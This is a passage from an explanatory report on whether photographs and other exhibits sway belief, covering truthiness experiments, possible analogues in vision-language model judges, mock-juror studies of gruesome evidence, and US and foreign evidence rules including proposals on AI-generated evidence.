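Photographs of the subject increased belief only for unfamiliar commodities, while photographs of the referent reduced it only for familiar ones. The overall effect of referent photographs was not significant in the second experiment alone. When the researchers combined the two experiments, both that effect and the difference between familiar and unfamiliar commodities were significant.

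Fluency explains both halves of this pattern. A photograph of betel helps people who could not otherwise picture it, but a photograph of shrimp helps less because most people can already picture shrimp. A photograph of roses is more disruptive when the subject is shrimp, which people would otherwise find easy to think about.

The conversational account does not easily explain why the referent photographs lowered belief, since they were just as relevant to the claim. Zhang and colleagues consider how people might still have treated the pictures as evidence. Perhaps a photograph makes a commodity seem important and therefore more likely to rise in price, so a picture of roses would count against the claim that shrimp will rise more. The pseudo-evidence account could explain the result in a similar way, since someone looking at roses might think of reasons for roses to become expensive.

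This alternative is serious because, on average across all the commodities, a picture raised belief that the commodity it showed would rise more in price and lowered belief that the other one would, as real evidence about that commodity might. But it doesn't explain the role of familiarity. A photograph should do most to make a commodity seem important when people know little about it, wherever its name comes in the sentence, yet referent photographs had their clearest effect on familiar commodities.

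The result also shows a limit of the opposite-claim test. If reversing a claim also changes its grammatical subject, a difference in fluency can be mistaken for weight given to the picture's content. The two footbridge claims avoid this problem because both are about what the town did with its footbridge.

Zhang and colleagues could not separate familiarity from ease of imagining, because the two correlated at 0.98 across their commodities. They also warn that people judging a dozen claims about obscure goods may not have been very engaged.

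The second experiment removed the labels naming the commodity in each photograph, and the subject photographs still raised acceptance by seven percentage points. This result is also puzzling, because people in a follow-up study could identify which unfamiliar commodity a photograph showed only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It is hard to see how a photograph makes betel easier to think about for someone who can't tell that it shows betel.

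### What could stand in for fluency in a model

The model counterparts below are hypotheses. A photograph can change the probabilities a VLM assigns to possible next words, whether or not the VLM feels ease. After a picture of a cactus, it may give a higher probability to the words of a sentence about cactuses. If training has linked predictable sentences with true ones, the probability of the answer "true" may rise too.

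On this hypothesis, the more a photograph raises the probability of a claim's wording, the more it should raise the rate of "true" answers. The effect should also be weaker when the photograph comes after the claim, because most VLMs process their input in order and a later photograph cannot change the probability of the claim's words.

The closest existing evidence is about repetition, whose effect varies between models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small language models play a social media user reading five news feeds that all contained one statement. The models then rated that statement and three new ones for truth, from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the rating by 0.98 points in Google's Gemma-3-4b and 1.01 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.10 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It had no significant effect in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano.

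Even the large increases may not have the same cause. Repetition raised Qwen's ratings of how important the statement was by more than its truth ratings, so it seems to have raised Qwen's ratings generally. Among the models with large increases, only Gemma's ratings rose most for truth. If photographs affect models in a similar way, some judges may show a clear truthiness effect and others none.

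### Finding support in writing

Pseudo-evidence has a more direct counterpart in models, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. A judge might write that macadamia nuts look like peach stones and then accept the claim partly because of that sentence.

Once such a sentence is in the reasoning, the model may not correct it. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted a false statement about the image at the start of ten VLMs' reasoning. On photographs of natural scenes, the models recovered and answered correctly only 50% of the time, though they could answer the same questions unaided. They were right 94% of the time when the inserted text had no content. When the evidence was text instead of an image, they recovered from the false statement 86% of the time. The models still attended to the image, but their reasoning almost never questioned the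 false statement.

Supporting text also affects VLMs that act as judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on whether answers to questions about images were correct, with and without a written explanation. Plausible explanations lowered c, a measure of response bias, by about 0.4 on average, so judges accepted both right and wrong answers more readily. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d', showed no clear change on average.

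The pattern resembles truthiness in people, though the shift is more than twice the 0.16 that related photographs produced in the 2015 mixed lists. The match between explanation and answer mattered, as the match between photograph and claim does for people. Explanations borrowed from other questions made judges much more likely to reject an answer, raising c by 0.95. Generic explanations raised it by only 0.08.

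In both studies, however, the researchers supplied the misleading text. The studies show that a model can be slow to reject a false or merely plausible statement, but not whether a decorative photograph leads a judge to write one. If it does, photographs should have more effect when the judge reasons in writing than when it answers immediately, and the written reasoning should mention details from the picture when the verdict changes. People showed a smaller effect when they took longer to answer, so a larger effect with written reasoning would be evidence against fluency as the cause.

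### What a model may have learned about illustrated claims

A model could also have learned something like the conversational inference from its training data. News reports, encyclopaedias and textbooks often put photographs next to accurate statements. If illustrated claims there were true more often than unillustrated ones, a model could have learned to favour illustrated claims. That habit would be reasonable for similar material, but it would cause errors wherever anyone can attach a picture to any claim.

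In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave three models examples of a made-up category, such as a green cube called a "dax", and tested whether the models extended the name to objects of the same shape or the same colour. The models generally relied more on shape when the examples were images than when they were descriptions. With descriptions, they tended to favour whichever feature came first, so they relied more on colour when given "colour red and shape cube" than when given "shape cube and colour red".

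Allen and colleagues suggest the models may have learned from human writing that people mention what is relevant. A photograph of a red cube shows its colour whether or not anyone cares about it, whereas a writer chooses to mention it. They present this as one possible explanation and did not test it.

If they are right, a description of a decorative photograph might influence an AI judge more than the photograph itself, because every detail in the description looks like something a writer chose to include. The choice to attach the photograph could still be a signal. An experimenter could test this by telling the judge either that the claim's author selected the photograph or that a website's software inserted it at random. The photograph should have more effect in the first case, a difference that a shift in word probabilities would not obviously explain.

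This test would be harder to interpret in people. The 2015 paper notes that people tend to discount a feeling of ease once they know its source, so learning that the pictures were random could reduce the effect under the fluency account too.

### Would a model need a contrast?

In the 2015 experiments, photographs had a detectable effect only when the same person saw some claims with photographs and others without. On the fluency account, the claims without photographs set the person's expectation of how easy a claim is to process.

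An AI judge often handles each claim in a fresh context, with no record of the claims before it. The same model may judge every claim both with and without a photograph, as the models tested by Omar and colleagues did with their sentences. That would create a contrast for a person, but it does so for a model only if the illustrated and unillustrated items are in the same context. If the effect requires this contrast, photographs should raise acceptance when a judge sees a mixed batch of claims, but make no difference when it sees one claim at a time.

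To test this, an experimenter could take 200 difficult trivia claims and have a model judge each one alone, once with a photograph and once without. The model would then judge the same claims in batches of 20, some with photographs on every claim, some with none and some with photographs on half. Each claim would appear in mixed batches both with and without its photograph. If the model behaves as people do, the photographs will affect its rulings only in the mixed batches.

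If the judge answers each claim before seeing the next, its first answer in a mixed batch should show no effect, because there is no contrast yet. If the judge receives the whole batch before answering, even its answer to the first claim could show an effect.

The experimenter would need many different batches, because neighbouring items can affect a rating. In Bouleimen and colleagues' experiment, differences between the surrounding feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as differences between the statements themselves.

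An effect on claims judged alone would show that the model doesn't need a contrast within its context. Training might have supplied the standard of comparison, or the model might have learned to associate photographs with truth. An effect only in mixed batches would be consistent with the fluency explanation but wouldn't prove it. The 2015 paper suggests that people may instead pay more attention to photographs when only some claims have them, and the same could be true of a model.

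In either case, developers should test a judge in the format they will use. A judge that passes a test on single claims could still favour the illustrated answers when it ranks a batch or chooses between two answers, only one of which has a picture.

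## Do photographs and other visual exhibits sway jurors?

The trivia experiments show that a picture with no bearing on a claim can make people slightly more likely to believe it. Photographs in a trial are usually relevant to the case, and they can also be shocking. Psychologists study their effect with mock jurors, people who read or listen to a case in an experiment and then give a verdict. On average, mock jurors convict more often when they see photographs of a victim's injuries than when they only read or hear about them. Several experiments have found no difference, though, and where there is one, it may be partly because the photographs gave jurors legitimate evidence.

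### One murder case, with and without photographs

Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, gave 102 psychology students in Australia, acting as mock jurors, written material from the trial of a man charged with murdering his wife. Some saw no photographs, some saw neutral ones and some saw gruesome ones, all from a real murder case. Half the students read detailed descriptions of the wounds to the victim's neck, and half read a version of the text without them.

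The University of New South Wales release *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007) reports that 8.8% of students who saw no photographs voted to convict, compared with 38.2% of those who saw neutral photographs and 41.2% of those who saw gruesome ones. Detailed descriptions made no difference to the conviction rate.

According to the release, gruesome evidence makes jurors "up to five times more likely to convict". That is roughly the ratio between the conviction rates with gruesome photographs (41.2%) and with no photographs (8.8%). Neutral photographs, which Reed (2007) describes in *The grim power of grim evidence* as pictures of the crime scene, raised convictions almost as much. Without the neutral condition, one would have attributed the whole increase to gore.

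The reason neutral photographs had such an effect is less clear. They may have given jurors information about the crime that the text lacked, or made the prosecution's account easier to picture. They may also have made the prosecution's case look better documented. Truthiness alone is an unlikely explanation, because each student judged a single case, and related photographs did not detectably affect belief in trivia claims when some people saw only claims with photographs and others saw only claims without them. The increase is also far larger than in the trivia experiments. The neutral photographs multiplied the odds of a conviction by about 6.4, compared with 1.17 in King-Nyberg's analysis.

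The sample was too small to measure either effect well. The percentages correspond to 3, 13 and 14 convictions in three groups of 34, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 6.4 runs from about 1.6 to 25. The gruesome photographs produced one more conviction than the neutral ones, but the interval for that comparison runs from less than half the odds of conviction to about three times the odds. The study therefore doesn't rule out that gruesome photographs affect jurors differently from neutral ones.

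Other measures suggest that gruesomeness may make a difference. Students who saw gruesome photographs were angrier with the defendant than those who saw none. They also considered the prosecution's evidence more adequate for a guilty verdict than students in either of the other two groups did, even though all three groups had read about the same case.

### What other experiments found

*Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) reports that a 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues found guilty verdicts to be more common with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones, but the effect was small. The effect was larger when the comparison group saw no visual evidence. This pattern, which also appeared in the 2006 experiment, suggests that some of a gruesome photograph's influence comes from something that neutral photographs share.

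Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments that tested whether emotion explains the effect on guilty verdicts. Only two of the nine had at least 50 people in each condition. All used mock jurors, most of them students or members of online panels, who knew that nobody would go to prison. Van Doorn and colleagues think the experiments probably underestimate emotion's influence, since gruesome evidence may affect people more in a real trial. But they note that real jurors discuss the case before deciding, which might make their decisions more rational.

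Some experiments have found no effect on verdicts. In *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making*, Nemeth (2002) tried to replicate a 1997 study by Douglas, Lyon and Ogloff in which gruesome photographs nearly doubled the conviction rate. In Nemeth's first experiment, neither photographs nor gruesome testimony affected verdicts or sentences. But participants did not rate the supposedly gruesome evidence as more gruesome than the rest, so the experiment was a poor test of whether gruesomeness affects jurors. In the second experiment, highly gruesome photographs again did not affect verdicts, but they led to more death sentences.

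Results in civil cases are also mixed. *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors’ Emotional Responses* (Salerno and Phalen, 2020) describes three earlier experiments. Photographs of a girl with a bleeding head wound led more mock jurors to find the defendant liable, and photographs of a child with a badly injured leg led to higher damages. Photographs of an injured hand made more people willing to award damages but did not change ratings of the defendant's negligence. In Salerno and Phalen's own experiment, a photograph of a severed leg had no significant overall effect on verdicts or damages. They suggest that photographs may have more influence when they show a child or the victim's whole body, but four experiments are too few to establish that.

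### When a rise in convictions is a mistake

Jurors who convict more often after seeing a photograph may not be giving it too much weight. A picture of a wound may show whether the attacker struck once or many times, which can be evidence of intent. Such a photograph has a likelihood ratio above 1, so it should move jurors towards conviction. Experimenters rarely know how far it should move them, because an experimental case has no correct conviction rate to compare with the jurors' rate.

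An earlier experiment by Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, from 2004, used only words, and it shows how easily evidence and emotion can be confused. Sixty-eight students read about a man charged with murdering his estranged wife. Of those who read that the killer stabbed her in the chest, 13.9% convicted, compared with 34.4% of those who read that the killer tortured her for more than half an hour. Reed points out that jurors might reasonably think an enraged husband more likely than a stranger to have tortured her. If so, the torture is evidence about who killed her, and some of the extra convictions may be justified.

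Whether jurors should consider a photograph also depends on what they are deciding. If the only dispute is who killed the victim, and the wounds would look the same whoever did it, a picture of them has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same picture may be relevant to the sentence, because it shows how much harm the killer did. The additional death sentences in Nemeth's second experiment are therefore weaker evidence of overweighting than additional guilty verdicts would have been. Bandes and Salerno (2015) similarly argue that psychology can show which emotions a photograph causes and how these affect deliberation, but that the purpose of deliberation is a legal question.

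A photograph could also change a verdict without changing anyone's view of the facts. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty will acquit if they require 90% certainty to convict, but will convict if anger lowers that requirement to 75%. Salerno and Phalen describe an experiment by Kassin and Garfield (1991) in which a visual depiction of a crime scene aroused mock jurors' emotions and led them to set a lower standard of proof. To distinguish a lower standard from a stronger belief, experimenters need to ask jurors for both a verdict and an estimate of how likely guilt is.

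### Separating shock from information

One way to test for undue influence is to change how shocking a photograph is while changing its information as little as possible. *Seeing red* (Salerno, 2017) did this by showing the same injuries in colour or in black and white. All the mock jurors judged a murder case with some non-gruesome photographs, and some also saw gruesome photographs of the victim in one of the two formats. The two experiments had 193 and 354 participants.

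The colour photographs made jurors feel more disgust, and this disgust was associated with more convictions. Jurors who saw the colour photographs were 2.5 times as likely to convict as those who had only a verbal account of the injuries, according to ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017). The black-and-white versions had no such effect. Salerno and Bottoms had earlier argued in The Jury Expert, a publication for trial lawyers, that emotion better explains results of this kind. Information could explain them only if the colour photographs revealed something that the black-and-white ones did not.

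That is a strong argument, though colour can carry some information, such as whether a dark patch is blood or mud. The evidence that colour photographs affect jurors differently from black-and-white ones is also weaker than it appears. The direct comparison between the two was only marginally significant in the second experiment, according to CONCEPT Professional Training's research summary, *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*. An effect that is significant for colour and not for black and white doesn't by itself show that the two differ.

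In the second experiment, Salerno also varied the strength of the defence case. Jurors who had only heard about the injuries convicted less often when the defence was strong. Among those who saw the gruesome colour photographs, the strength of the defence mattered much less. This is hard to explain by saying the jurors learned more from the photographs, because a juror who gave a photograph its proper weight should still respond to a better defence.

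In the severed-leg case, Salerno and Phalen instead used a photograph that had almost nothing to do with the disputed question. They took the case from a real lawsuit in which a driver hit a guardrail, part of which entered the car and cut off his leg. Both sides agreed on this but disagreed about whether the manufacturer had knowingly made a component smaller to save money, despite the danger.

All 211 mock jurors read a medical description of the injury and saw neutral photographs of the car and guardrail. Some also saw photographs, in colour or in black and white, of medical staff working on the severed leg. The jurors gave a verdict and said how far they agreed with ten inferences from the evidence, five for each side. None of the inferences concerned the injury; one was that the company knew the component was unsafe.

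The photograph raised disgust by about 0.48 points on a five-point scale. Jurors who felt more disgust agreed more with the plaintiff's unrelated evidence and less with the company's, and both tendencies were associated with verdicts against the company. The shifts in agreement were small. If we multiply the photograph's effect on disgust by the association between disgust and agreement, the disgust it caused would account for about 0.17 points more agreement with the plaintiff's evidence and 0.09 points less with the company's, on seven-point scales.

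Jurors who saw the photograph did not find the company liable significantly more often overall. Their average damages award was about $6.0 million, compared with $7.1 million among those who did not see it, but the difference was not significant. Salerno and Phalen infer that jurors learned little from the photograph about how bad the injury was.

The argument that disgust biased the jurors depends on a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the photograph but could not assign disgust, so people already inclined to blame the company may have felt more of it. The jurors also appear to have given their verdicts before rating the evidence and reporting their emotions. If so, some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their verdicts. Black-and-white photographs did not reduce disgust in this case, so the 2017 result doesn't extend to every photograph.

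Researchers also disagree about which emotion matters. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty attributed the effect to anger at the defendant. In the review by van Doorn and colleagues, disgust explained some of the effect in three of the six experiments that tested it. Those three were generally of higher quality than the others. Most tests of anger, sadness and fear did not show that these emotions explained the effect.

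A cleaner test of whether emotion affects jurors' judgments would make people angry or sad by some means other than the photographs. Salerno and Phalen cite research in which people angry about something else judged the same act to be more intentional. But when Nemeth put mock jurors in an angry or sad mood in the second experiment, their verdicts did not change.

Phalen, Salerno and Nadler, in *White Mock Jurors' Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs*, varied the victim's race, which should have no bearing on a photograph's weight as evidence. Photographs of the victim's body increased White participants' convictions through emotions such as anger and disgust when she was White or Latina, but not when she was Black. Adding photographs of her alive, which don't show who killed her, increased convictions through emotions about her suffering only when she was White.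 Like the results from the severed-leg case, these concern effects that pass through reported emotion, so they don't show how much the photographs changed verdicts overall.

### How this differs from truthiness

Truthiness photographs are bland and seem to work by making a claim easier to take in, while gruesome photographs seem to work by making people want to hold someone responsible. Descriptions worked about as well as photographs in the celebrity experiments, but gruesome descriptions had no effect on verdicts in the 2006 murder case. *Gruesome evidence*, a master's thesis, also found that gruesome photographs raised ratings of guilt but gruesome descriptions didn't change them.

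The two explanations lead to different predictions when the defence shows the photograph. Suppose a defence lawyer shows a picture of the victim's wounds while arguing that someone else caused them. If the picture works through truthiness, it should help the defence, because it accompanies the defence's claim. If it works through disgust, it may hurt the defendant, who is the only person the jurors can punish.

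Research on verbal evidence suggests that emotional appeals can hurt the side that makes them. Salerno and Bottoms describe research in which defence lawyers, seeking a lighter sentence, told mock jurors that the defendant had been abused as a child. Jurors sometimes became more punitive, and in discussion they were more likely to ignore the abuse or hold it against the defendant than to treat it as a reason for leniency.

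An AI judge could behave similarly without feeling disgust, because its training text may have linked severe injuries with guilty verdicts or large awards. An experimenter could test for this in the severed-leg case by checking whether the photograph changes the judge's view of what the company knew.

Ordinary truthiness might affect jurors too. In another article for The Jury Expert, Newman and Feigenson gave the example of a lawyer who illustrated a closing argument with a stock photograph of a cash machine, to suggest that new managers had treated their company like one. They noted that nobody had yet tested how such decorative photographs affect legal judgments.

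Jason Barnes, a trial consultant who responded to the article, pointed out that opponents in court can attack a misleading picture. If one side illustrates an alleged telephone agreement with a photograph of a handshake, the other can tell the jury that nobody shook hands. Barnes thought it would be harder to attack a subtler picture, such as a photograph of the defendant beside a ticked list of the terms he supposedly accepted.

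### Brain scans, animations and 3D models

It is often the defence that introduces brain scans in criminal trials. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) describes the case of Herbert Weinstein, who admitted strangling his wife and throwing her from a twelfth-floor apartment. His lawyers presented scans showing a cyst that they said had disrupted his brain function, and he later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of manslaughter. The paper also cites a review of 553 criminal cases, in which the prosecution used neuroscience to argue for harsher treatment in only 7%.

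To test whether a brain scan itself persuades, experimenters have to give two groups of mock jurors the same testimony about the brain and show the scan to only one group. Some studies have done this, but others have compared testimony and a scan with no neuroscience at all, so they can't separate the scan's effect from the testimony's. Reviewing the research, Aono and colleagues conclude that neuroscientific evidence can make some decisions more lenient, particularly on the death penalty, but that adding an image has no special effect. This is consistent with the failed attempts to replicate McCabe and Castel's result with articles about brain research. The review focuses on verdicts, sentences and beliefs about the defendant, so it offers little evidence on whether scans help jurors understand the testimony.

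Unlike brain scans, computer animations show jurors a version of the disputed event. Newman and Feigenson cite an experimental study by Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006) as evidence that animations can influence decisions about liability. An animation may make an expert's account easier to follow, but it also has to show details that the evidence may leave uncertain, such as exactly how a car moved. It could therefore influence a verdict because jurors understand the account better or because they treat those details as established facts, and the verdict alone doesn't show which happened.

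At least one study has compared 3D exhibits directly with photographs. In *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence*, Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues (2019) played 91 mock jurors a recorded trial about a man who fractured his skull on the way home from a pub. The jurors had to decide whether the defendant had pushed him or he had fallen. As a forensic expert described the injury, some jurors saw photographs of a skull from an archaeological dig, others saw a 3D computer model of it, and others passed round a 3D-printed copy.

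| Exhibit | Jurors | Voted guilty | Said they understood the technical language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 24 | 25% | 79% |
| 3D computer model | 34 | 24% | 88% |
| 3D-printed copy | 33 | 45% | 94% |

Errickson and colleagues conclude that 3D imaging improves understanding, but the differences between the groups were not significant. They also relied on jurors' own reports of whether they had understood the language, rather than testing them. Jurors who found the exhibit clearer were significantly more likely to say they had understood, but people who find a trial easy to follow might give favourable answers to both questions.

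The verdicts also did not differ significantly between the three groups, although jurors who saw the printed copy voted guilty at nearly twice the rate of those who saw photographs. Because every juror saw an exhibit, the experiment can't show whether any exhibit persuaded more than the expert's words alone.

The jurors' reasons suggest one way an exhibit could mislead. About 62% of those who voted guilty cited the force needed to break the skull, but nobody had discussed force during the trial. The jurors had inferred it themselves, and no expert had told them whether a fall could have caused the same fracture.

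## How do courts keep an exhibit to its proper weight?

Common-law courts control an exhibit's influence mainly by deciding whether jurors may see it and in what form. In US federal courts, judges make these decisions under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which give them several ways to keep a shocking or misleading picture from the jury. Once jurors have seen a picture, judges rely largely on instructions, which often fail in experiments.

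### One photograph under the rules

Suppose a man is on trial for stabbing his neighbour to death. The defence accepts that she died of a stab wound to the chest but argues that someone else stabbed her. The prosecution wants to show the jury a colour autopsy photograph of the wound.

The photograph must first be relevant. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it changes, even slightly, the probability of a fact that matters to the case, which means that its likelihood ratio for that fact is not 1. The photograph's ratio is 1 for who stabbed the victim but well above 1 for the cause of death. The drafters explained in their note to Rule 401 that evidence can be relevant to a fact that nobody disputes, so the photograph meets this test. They gave no formula for probative value and, in the note reproduced by govinfo (2011), called its assessment "a matter of analysis and reasoning".

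The harder test is Rule 403, under which a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. The drafters defined unfair prejudice as a tendency to make jurors decide on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. In their note, reprinted in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), they add that judges may consider whether the same point could be proved another way. Here, the medical examiner can describe the wound, or both sides can sign a stipulation, which is an agreed statement of fact.

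In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court endorsed comparing a piece of evidence with other ways of proving the same fact. It held that the trial judge should have accepted a defendant's offer to admit an earlier felony conviction, instead of letting jurors learn what the crime was. But the Court also said that prosecutors can usually prove their case with the evidence they choose, so the defence usually can't keep out an autopsy photograph just by conceding the cause of death.

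The judge also has options between admitting the photograph and excluding it. According to vLex's *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, a textbook section, judges may limit the number of such photographs or jurors' exposure to them. A judge could also require a black-and-white print, a close crop of the wound, or a diagram.

The word "substantially" in Rule 403 favours admission. Suppose the defendant also denied that the attacker meant to kill, and the depth of the wound gave the photograph a likelihood ratio of 1.2 on that question. Shocked jurors might treat it as 1.5. In log-odds, the photograph should raise their belief by 0.18 but would raise it by 0.41. Excluding it would therefore leave their belief 0.18 too low, while admitting it would leave their belief 0.22 too high. A judge who wanted only to minimise the error would exclude the photograph. Under Rule 403 the judge would probably admit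 it, because a harm of 0.22 does not substantially outweigh a value of 0.18.

Courts don't make such calculations, but Lewis (1989), in *Proof and Prejudice*, objected to the same feature of the rule, which remains in the federal test. He argued that admitting evidence whose prejudice outweighs its value, but not substantially, makes wrongful convictions more likely and so conflicts with the constitutional requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

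If the judge excludes the photograph, the medical examiner might point to a drawing of a torso instead. Under Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024, such a drawing is an illustrative aid. It helps jurors understand evidence or an argument but is not evidence. Lawyers use these aids in every trial, according to minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, but no federal rule covered them before Rule 107. According to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* (2024), the judge weighs an aid's usefulness against the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion and delay. Jurors can't take it into their deliberations unless all parties agree or the judge finds good cause. The rule would also cover a purely decorative picture, such as Newman and Feigenson's stock photograph of a cash machine.

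Rule 1006 covers summaries that count as evidence. If a pathologist took 300 photographs of a victim's forty wounds, the prosecution could offer a chart of the wounds to prove what the photographs show. The judge can admit the chart even if jurors never see the photographs, so a summary can keep most of the information while removing most of the shock.

Whoever offers a photograph must also authenticate it by showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the photograph genuine. The medical examiner's testimony that it shows the victim's body would normally be enough.

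If the judge admits the photograph, the defence can ask for a limiting instruction under Rule 105. The judge would tell jurors to use the photograph in deciding how the victim died, but not who killed her. A judge who expects jurors to disregard the instruction can exclude the photograph instead, as Carolina Academic Press' *§ 8.07 Relationship with Rule 403 and the Hearsay Rule* (2018) notes.

### Do instructions and substitutes work?

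Jurors do not reliably follow limiting instructions. In *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, Wissler and Saks (1985) gave 160 adults a summary of a trial for murder or car theft. Some learned that the defendant had an earlier conviction, which the judge told them to consider only in deciding whether to believe his testimony. Among those who read that he had been convicted of the same crime before, 75% found him guilty, compared with 42.5% of those who read of no earlier conviction. The earlier conviction made no clear difference to how believable they found him, so they seem to have treated it as evidence of guilt, which the judge had forbidden.

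Jurors may disregard evidence more readily when the judge's reason is that it is unreliable. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury*, Kassin and Sommers (1997) had mock jurors read about a murder case with weak evidence, and 24% convicted. When the case also included a recorded telephone call in which the defendant incriminated himself, 79% convicted. The rate fell to 24% when the judge told jurors to disregard the recording because it was barely audible, but only to 55% when the judge's reason was that the police had obtained it illegally.

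In a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, inadmissible evidence affected verdicts even when judges told jurors to ignore it, though explaining the ruling could improve compliance (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*).

An autopsy photograph looks like the difficult case, although the experiments by Wissler and Saks and by Kassin and Sommers did not test photographs. The photograph is genuine and accurate, so the judge can't tell jurors it is unreliable. The judge can only tell them that it doesn't bear on one of the questions they must answer, though they may still use it on another.

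There is less evidence on substitutes. Black-and-white prints seemed to help in Salerno's 2017 experiments but did not reduce disgust in the severed-leg case. In Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's murder case, neutral photographs raised convictions almost as much as gruesome ones, while detailed descriptions made no difference. The medical examiner's testimony therefore has the best support of the substitutes, though mostly from one small experiment.

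### Judges see the exhibits they exclude

A judge normally has to look at an autopsy photograph to decide whether jurors should see it. In a jury trial, this can't directly affect the verdict, but the same judge may later choose the sentence. If there is no jury, the judge also decides guilt.

Judges have trouble disregarding evidence too. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested 265 judges on hypothetical cases. Inadmissible information, such as a privileged conversation between a lawyer and client, often influenced their decisions. But they were able to ignore some information, such as what a police search had found when they were deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it.

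A shocking photograph could also distort a judge's decision on whether to admit it. If disgust affects judges as it seemed to affect mock jurors in the severed-leg case, they may overestimate the photograph's probative value when applying Rule 403. Nobody has shown that this happens. A court could reduce the risk by having a different judge rule on the photograph, or by ruling from a written description if it is detailed enough.

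### Proposals on AI-generated evidence

Federal rulemakers have spent three years considering whether the existing rules are adequate for AI, and so far have not changed them. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee that drafts the rules separates the problem of evidence that everyone agrees an AI system produced, such as a facial-recognition match, from the problem of fabricated evidence that a party presents as genuine.

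Proposed Rule 707 addresses the first problem. An expert who relies on an AI system already has to show that its results are reliable, but it is unclear whether a witness who only ran the system has to do the same. Rule 707 would apply the experts' standard to both. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad.

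In May 2026 the committee redrafted the proposal to cover only AI and to require, in all but exceptional cases, an expert who can explain how the system produced the result. It then decided to consult technical experts before putting the new version out for comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

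Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate but sees the same gap. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

The committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would replace the low standard of authentication in disputed cases. A party that called a photograph an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the photograph was more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool the witness too, so the medical examiner's word might no longer suffice in the stabbing case. But a photograph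 that the judge considered 51% likely to be authentic would still reach the jurors, who would have to discount it themselves.

The committee decided in May that such a rule was not yet warranted, partly because courts had seen so few disputes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to the survey (1.6%) said a party in one of their cases had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Brinsa points out that the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment, although nobody has established that AI produced the recording.

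The committee discussed deepfakes again on October 15, 2026, and Brinsa reported five days later that it had not approved the draft. By then the committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts, had suggested eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge, including missing metadata and gaps in the record of who had held the file. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the item. The others concern the file's records and outside evidence.

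*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes non-binding advice that judges should neither accept a claim that evidence is fake merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. Ontario is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text was due in November.

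### Courts that weigh evidence freely

Many courts in continental Europe rely less on exclusion. In Germany, professional judges, joined by lay judges in many criminal cases, weigh the evidence according to their own conviction. They have no jury to shield from the autopsy photograph, so they would look at it and try to give it no more than its proper weight. German courts exclude some evidence, such as evidence the police obtained by forbidden methods, but they have no close equivalent of Rule 403.

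German judges must give written reasons for a conviction, so a higher court can review how they weighed the evidence and overturn the conviction if the reasoning is defective. American juries ordinarily give no reasons, which makes it more important to control what jurors see. In *Evidence Law Adrift* (1997), the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška links the common law's exclusionary rules partly to the division of work between judge and jury.

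American courts are less strict about excluding unfairly prejudicial evidence when a judge sits without a jury. In *Gulf States Utilities v. Ecodyne* (1981), a federal appeals court called such exclusions useless in these trials, reasoning that a judge who can recognise the improper inference can also disregard it. The experiments by Wistrich and colleagues give reason to doubt that judges can do this. Written reasons don't fully solve the problem, because a judge influenced by a photograph may sincerely attribute the verdict to other evidence.

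### Estimating an exhibit's value in advance

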